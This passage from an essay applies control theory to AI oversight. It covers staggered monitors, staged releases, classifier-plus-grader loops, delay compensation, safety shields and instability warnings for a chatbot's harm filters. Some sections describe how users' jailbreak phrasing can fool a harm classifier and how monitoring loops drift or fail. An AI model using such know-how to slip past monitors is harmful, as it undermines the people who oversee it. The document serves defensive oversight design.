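Companies with several monitoring teams can shorten the gaps between checks by staggering the checks. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), staggering N monitors cuts the longest period without a check to 1/N of what it would be if they all checked at once. But staggering doesn't speed up detection that depends on accumulating evidence, because the total number of checks stays the same. It is therefore more useful for catching obvious failures than for detecting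 a small rise in the harm rate.

### Releasing to a few users first

Staged release limits how many people a new model or a looser filter can affect before reports of harm arrive. Suppose a new version gives 50 harmful answers per 100,000, and the company wants to see ten of them before it withdraws the version. At full release, with 100,000 answers a week, the first ten occur in about a day and a half. But if the company takes three weeks to grade the answers and act on them, another 150 occur during that time. If only 5 percent of users have the new version, the first ten take four weeks, and only seven or eight more occur during the three-week wait.

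Gathering the evidence takes ten harmful answers with or without staged release. Staged release reduces the harm that happens after the evidence exists but before anyone can use it. However, the company takes seven weeks instead of about three to reach a decision, and most users get a good version later.

The stages also have to be longer than the delay. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) mention in *Balancing Risk and Reward* that Apple's App Store offers a phased release on a fixed seven-day schedule. If the first reports took three weeks to arrive, a release on that schedule would reach everyone before then.

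Li, Mao and Bojinov propose using the data so far to choose how many users get the new version at each stage of a release. The company sets a budget for the total damage the release may do and a small acceptable risk of exceeding it. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over five stages, for example, allows about 1 percent per stage. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much worse the new version is than the old one. It then picks the largest group, up to half of the users, that keeps the risk of exhausting the remaining budget within that stage's allowance. If even a small group is too risky, no users get the new version in the next stage.

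This algorithm uses the outcomes of earlier stages, so a company whose reports arrive late would have to wait for them or set aside part of the budget for harm not yet reported. It also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users have. Jailbreaks can violate this assumption. If three people discover a jailbreak during a small trial and it becomes public knowledge by the full release, the trial will have underestimated the harm.

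### A fast signal corrected by a slow one

An oversight loop can also use two measurements, as water utilities do with chlorine tests and laboratory analysis. An automatic classifier scores every answer, and staff adjust the filters daily to hold the number of flagged answers at a target. Human graders establish the true harm rate weeks later, and staff use it to reset the target.

Suppose the limit is 20 harmful answers per 100,000, and the classifier flags 100 answers per 100,000 when graders find 20 harmful ones. Staff therefore hold flags at 100. Then users learn to phrase requests in a way that halves the number of flags per harmful answer. Flags drop to 50, and staff take this as an improvement and relax the filters until flags return to 100. The daily chart now shows flags on target, but the true harm rate is 40, double the limit. The fast correction made matters worse, because staff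 would not have relaxed the filters if they had ignored the classifier.

When the graders' results arrive, they show 40 harmful answers for 100 flags. The ratio is now 0.4, so staff lower the target to 50 flags and the harm rate returns to 20. If the correction takes three weeks, the drift has caused about 60 extra harmful answers.

Staff should compare the graders' count with the flags from the same week. The ratio between the two describes the classifier and ideally doesn't depend on how strict the filters were. Late grading then makes the flag target out of date but can't make the loop oscillate. For the same reason, staff can average the ratio over several weeks without destabilising the loop, and they need to, because a single week's count of about ten harmful answers is off by a third on average. If they instead raised or lowered the flag target by a running total of confirmed excesses,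 they would again be using integral control with a delay.

Overman and Bayati's overseer also pairs fast scores with slowly confirmed losses, but it keeps a running total of the losses, so late reports can still cause bursts of harm.

Two-speed oversight has another weakness if the filter uses the same classifier that measures harm. Tightening the filter removes the harmful answers that the classifier recognises and leaves those it misses. The ratio between flags and actual harm changes with every correction, and flags can fall to zero while harm continues. The company should measure harm with a separate classifier, and its graders have to check a random sample that includes unflagged answers.

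### Acting on a prediction

The players in Sterman's beer game overcorrected because they forgot orders that had not yet arrived. The Smith predictor, a controller design from 1957, keeps track of such corrections. For the chatbot, staff would do the following each week:

1. Take the newest measured excess, which is two weeks old.
2. Subtract the expected effect of every filter change that has gone live since then.
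3. Correct for a fraction K of the result.
4. When the count for the current week eventually arrives, compare it with what the model predicted for that week.

The fourth step catches disturbances that the model didn't predict. MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time* feeds the gap between prediction and measurement back through a filter so that the controller responds to these disturbances. For the staff, a gap could mean that users have found a new trick or that a filter change worked less well than expected.

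With K = 0.5, a jump of 10 would last for weeks 0 to 2 and then shrink to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, without the overshoot of the original rule. The first correction still arrives in week 3, because predicting the staff's own corrections can't reveal a trick that nobody has measured.

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, writes the signal that the controller receives as

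y − yₙ + y₀

where y is the measured output, yₙ is the model's output with the delay and y₀ is the model's output without it. If the model is right and nothing else disturbs the system, y and yₙ cancel. The controller then sees only y₀, and it can correct as strongly as if there were no delay. In the weekly rule, that means any K below 2.

This depends on knowing the delay. Suppose staff use K = 0.8 and believe their data are two weeks old, but a change in the grading process has made the data three weeks old. The table gives the excess after a jump of 10 in week 0.

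| Week | Delay as assumed | Delay one week longer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −5.3 |

By week 6 the staff have almost solved the problem. For the week 7 change, they use a count that they believe comes from week 4, after their first correction. The count actually comes from week 3, before that correction, and still shows an excess of 10. They conclude that the correction failed and repeat most of it, and after that the swings grow.

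Wafi proves that, for stable systems, a small enough error in the assumed delay cannot destabilise the loop. By the same argument in weekly steps, the loop stays stable with an error of e weeks if K is below 2/(2e + 1). This bound is 0.67 for an error of one week and 0.4 for two weeks, whether the assumed delay is too long or too short. Even with a one-week error, the predictor therefore stays stable at a larger gain than the plain rule, whose limit with three-week-old data is 0.445.

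When the system itself responds gradually, a control loop can tolerate a large error in the assumed delay but not a smaller one. In *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, Grimholt and Skogestad tuned a predictor tightly for a simulated process with a delay of 1. The loop became unstable when the true delay was longer by 0.48 to 0.85, or by more than 1.38, but was stable in between. It also became unstable when the true delay was shorter by 0.45 to 0.66. An ordinary PID controller becomes unstable only when the delay is longer than expected.

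Grimholt and Skogestad also question whether the Smith predictor is worth the trouble, and they advise against using it. They compared controllers tuned to be equally robust by a standard measure. For a process that consists only of a delay, the case closest to the chatbot, the predictor reduced the error by just 2 to 11 percent compared with a well-tuned controller without one. For processes with gradual responses, a PID controller did better than the predictor.

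For oversight, that advice seems right about tight tuning but too strong about keeping a record of pending corrections. Listing recent filter changes takes almost no effort and prevents the players' mistake, as long as staff keep the gain moderate. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) recommends predictors for long but regular delays. For delays that vary unpredictably, it describes explicit models as unreliable and favors training controllers on many different delays. Staff could similarly simulate their correction rule with a range of delays before adopting it.

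### Shields for the worst case

Some harms must not happen even once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that only prevention works against irreversible harm, since any loop that responds only after detecting harm is too late. Adding a human review step can catch more errors, but it also slows the response.

A *shield* is software that checks each action before an AI system takes it and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes shields that work with old information. In one example, a car detects a pedestrian after a known delay, so its actions have to be safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached in that time.

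Building such a shield starts with modeling the situation as a game between the AI system and its environment, which the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The first step is to compute which actions are safe when information is current. The calculation is then repeated for delays of one step, two steps and so on, discarding the states from which the system can no longer stay safe. The finished shield keeps a record of the actions whose effects it hasn't yet observed, and allows a new action only if it is safe in every state the system could now be in.

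The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) reports the most complete tests. In one test, a robot collected treasures in a grid with dead ends while avoiding a child who chased it. The results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. In the other, shields stopped a reckless simulated driver from hitting another car at an intersection, and each step of delay was half a second.

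| Delay (steps) | Treasures collected | Times the shield intervened | Seconds to compute the intersection shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1 | 117.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 36.0 | 150.4 | 13 |
| 2 | 34.6 | 160.1 | 48 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 182.2 | 167 |

The shields prevented collisions in every driving scenario tested, including some with pedestrians. But with a delay of three steps, the robot collected 40 percent fewer treasures. These figures are for shields that listed the safe actions before the robot chose. Shields that only replaced unsafe choices intervened less often, but the robot collected fewer treasures with them.

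Cano Córdoba also proves that being far from an unsafe state does not guarantee that a system can be kept safe when information is delayed. In some games, no strategy can keep the system safe at a given delay, even from a state arbitrarily many steps away from any unsafe one.

The chatbot's staff could apply the same worst-case reasoning to relaxing the filters. Suppose the harm rate can't rise by more than 3 per 100,000 in a week. By the time a change takes effect, the count it was based on is three weeks old, so the rate could be 9 higher. Staff would relax the filters only if the count was below 11, even though the limit is 20. Guarding against the fastest possible rise would make the chatbot refuse harmless questions in most weeks.

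They would also have to know that the rate can't rise faster. Shields depend entirely on such assumptions. Cano Córdoba says his shields need a deterministic model, are often too cautious, and have no defined behaviour when reality departs from the model. In the driving tests, the model rounded positions and speeds, so the system sometimes reached states for which the shield had no safe action, though no accident followed. Nobody has a model of this kind for open-ended conversation. Shields seem more practical for narrow actions by AI agents, such as deleting files or sending payments, where developers can list the dangerous states.

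### Noticing that a loop is losing stability

All these designs rely on estimates of the delay and the gain, and both can change without anyone noticing. The warning sign in the December 2025 drone study by van Beers and colleagues doesn't require these estimates. It is a rise in the similarity between successive readings, measured by their *lag-1 autocorrelation*. The autocorrelation is 0 if successive readings are unrelated and 1 if each one perfectly predicts the next.

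The main experiment consisted of 247 flights, some with undamaged propellers and others with 10 or 15 percent of one propeller's blade tip missing. The software removed slow trends from each rotor's speed and calculated the autocorrelation over windows of 300 readings, or 0.6 seconds. A randomly chosen autocorrelation value from the flights with 10 percent damage was higher than one from the undamaged flights 59 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. With 15 percent damage, it was higher 76 percent of the time. The increase in autocorrelation is clear over many flights, but a single flight with light damage would often have looked normal.

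The method also needs a healthy baseline for comparison. If the loop was already close to instability when the baseline was recorded, it may fail before the signal changes noticeably. The method doesn't show how close the loop is to failing or what is wrong.

Averaging a harm signal creates autocorrelation by itself because neighbouring averages share most of their data. A four-week moving average of unrelated counts has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.75, and an exponential average with w = 0.2 has 0.8. If staff smoothed their chart more heavily, the warning would go off even though the loop was no less stable. They should therefore calculate autocorrelation from raw counts.

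However, raw counts are scarce. A window of 300 weekly counts would cover almost six years. With one year of counts, chance alone moves the estimate by about 0.14.

The lag-1 measure may also be the wrong one for a loop with a long delay. If random disturbances hit the chatbot's weekly loop and we ignore sampling error, the autocorrelation of the true harm rate is

1 / (1 + K − K²)

The correlation between readings one week apart is 0.83 for K = 0.3, 0.80 for K = 0.5 and 0.81 at the stability limit, so it would give little warning of instability. The loop fails by oscillating with a period of about ten weeks, so readings five weeks apart tend to have opposite signs. Their correlation changes much more, from −0.14 at K = 0.3 to −0.70 at K = 0.5 and −0.95 at K = 0.6. Staff who know their loop's delay could watch for this change. Nobody has yet shown that either measure works for AI oversight.

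### A design for the chatbot

We can now choose a review interval, an amount of smoothing and a gain for the chatbot. The data are again two weeks old, and each weekly reading has a typical error of about 6. The table compares the original rule with three alternatives. The second column shows the net number of extra harmful answers after a trick adds 10 to the harm rate, at 100,000 answers a week. The fourth column shows how far measurement noise alone typically moves the true harm rate.

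| Rule | Extra harmful answers | Overshoot | Movement due to noise | Filter changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, K = 0.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 52 |
| Weekly, K = 0.15 | 67 | None | 2.1 | 52 |
| Weekly with prediction, K = 0.3 | 53 | None | 2.7 | 52 |
| Every four weeks, two-week average, K = 0.7 | 67 | None | 3.3 | 13 |

The original rule has the lowest net harm only because its weeks of needless refusals offset the weeks of excess. It also changes the true rate by more than the error in the readings it responds to.

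A weekly review with K = 0.15 and no averaging before the correction is probably the best choice here. The running total already averages out much of the noise, and a four-week exponential average would make the loop overshoot. Prediction with K = 0.3 prevents about 14 more harmful answers per trick, but it makes the true rate somewhat noisier and requires a good estimate of each filter's effect.

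The weekly rule also tolerates errors in the assumed delay and filter strength. If legal sign-off adds a week to the delay, the rate overshoots by only 0.6. If filter changes are twice as strong as expected, it overshoots by 2.6. If both happen, it overshoots by 5.6 but still settles.

A company that has to test every filter change thoroughly may prefer the four-week schedule. It requires a quarter as many changes and allows the same average harm after a new trick, though it produces more movement due to noise. Staff can also judge each change before they make the next, whereas under the weekly rule they always have several changes whose effects they haven't seen.

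Neither schedule can handle harm that spreads quickly. With K = 0.15, the weekly rule cannot control an excess that doubles in less than about four and a half weeks. Raising the gain for all harm would bring back the swings, so the company needs a separate emergency rule. For instance, if the daily classifier count doubles within a few days, staff could switch on a strict temporary filter for the affected topic and keep it on until the graders catch up. They should record when it was on and leave those weeks out of the running total. Otherwise the low harm rate would cause the weekly rule to relax the permanent filters just before the temporary one comes off.
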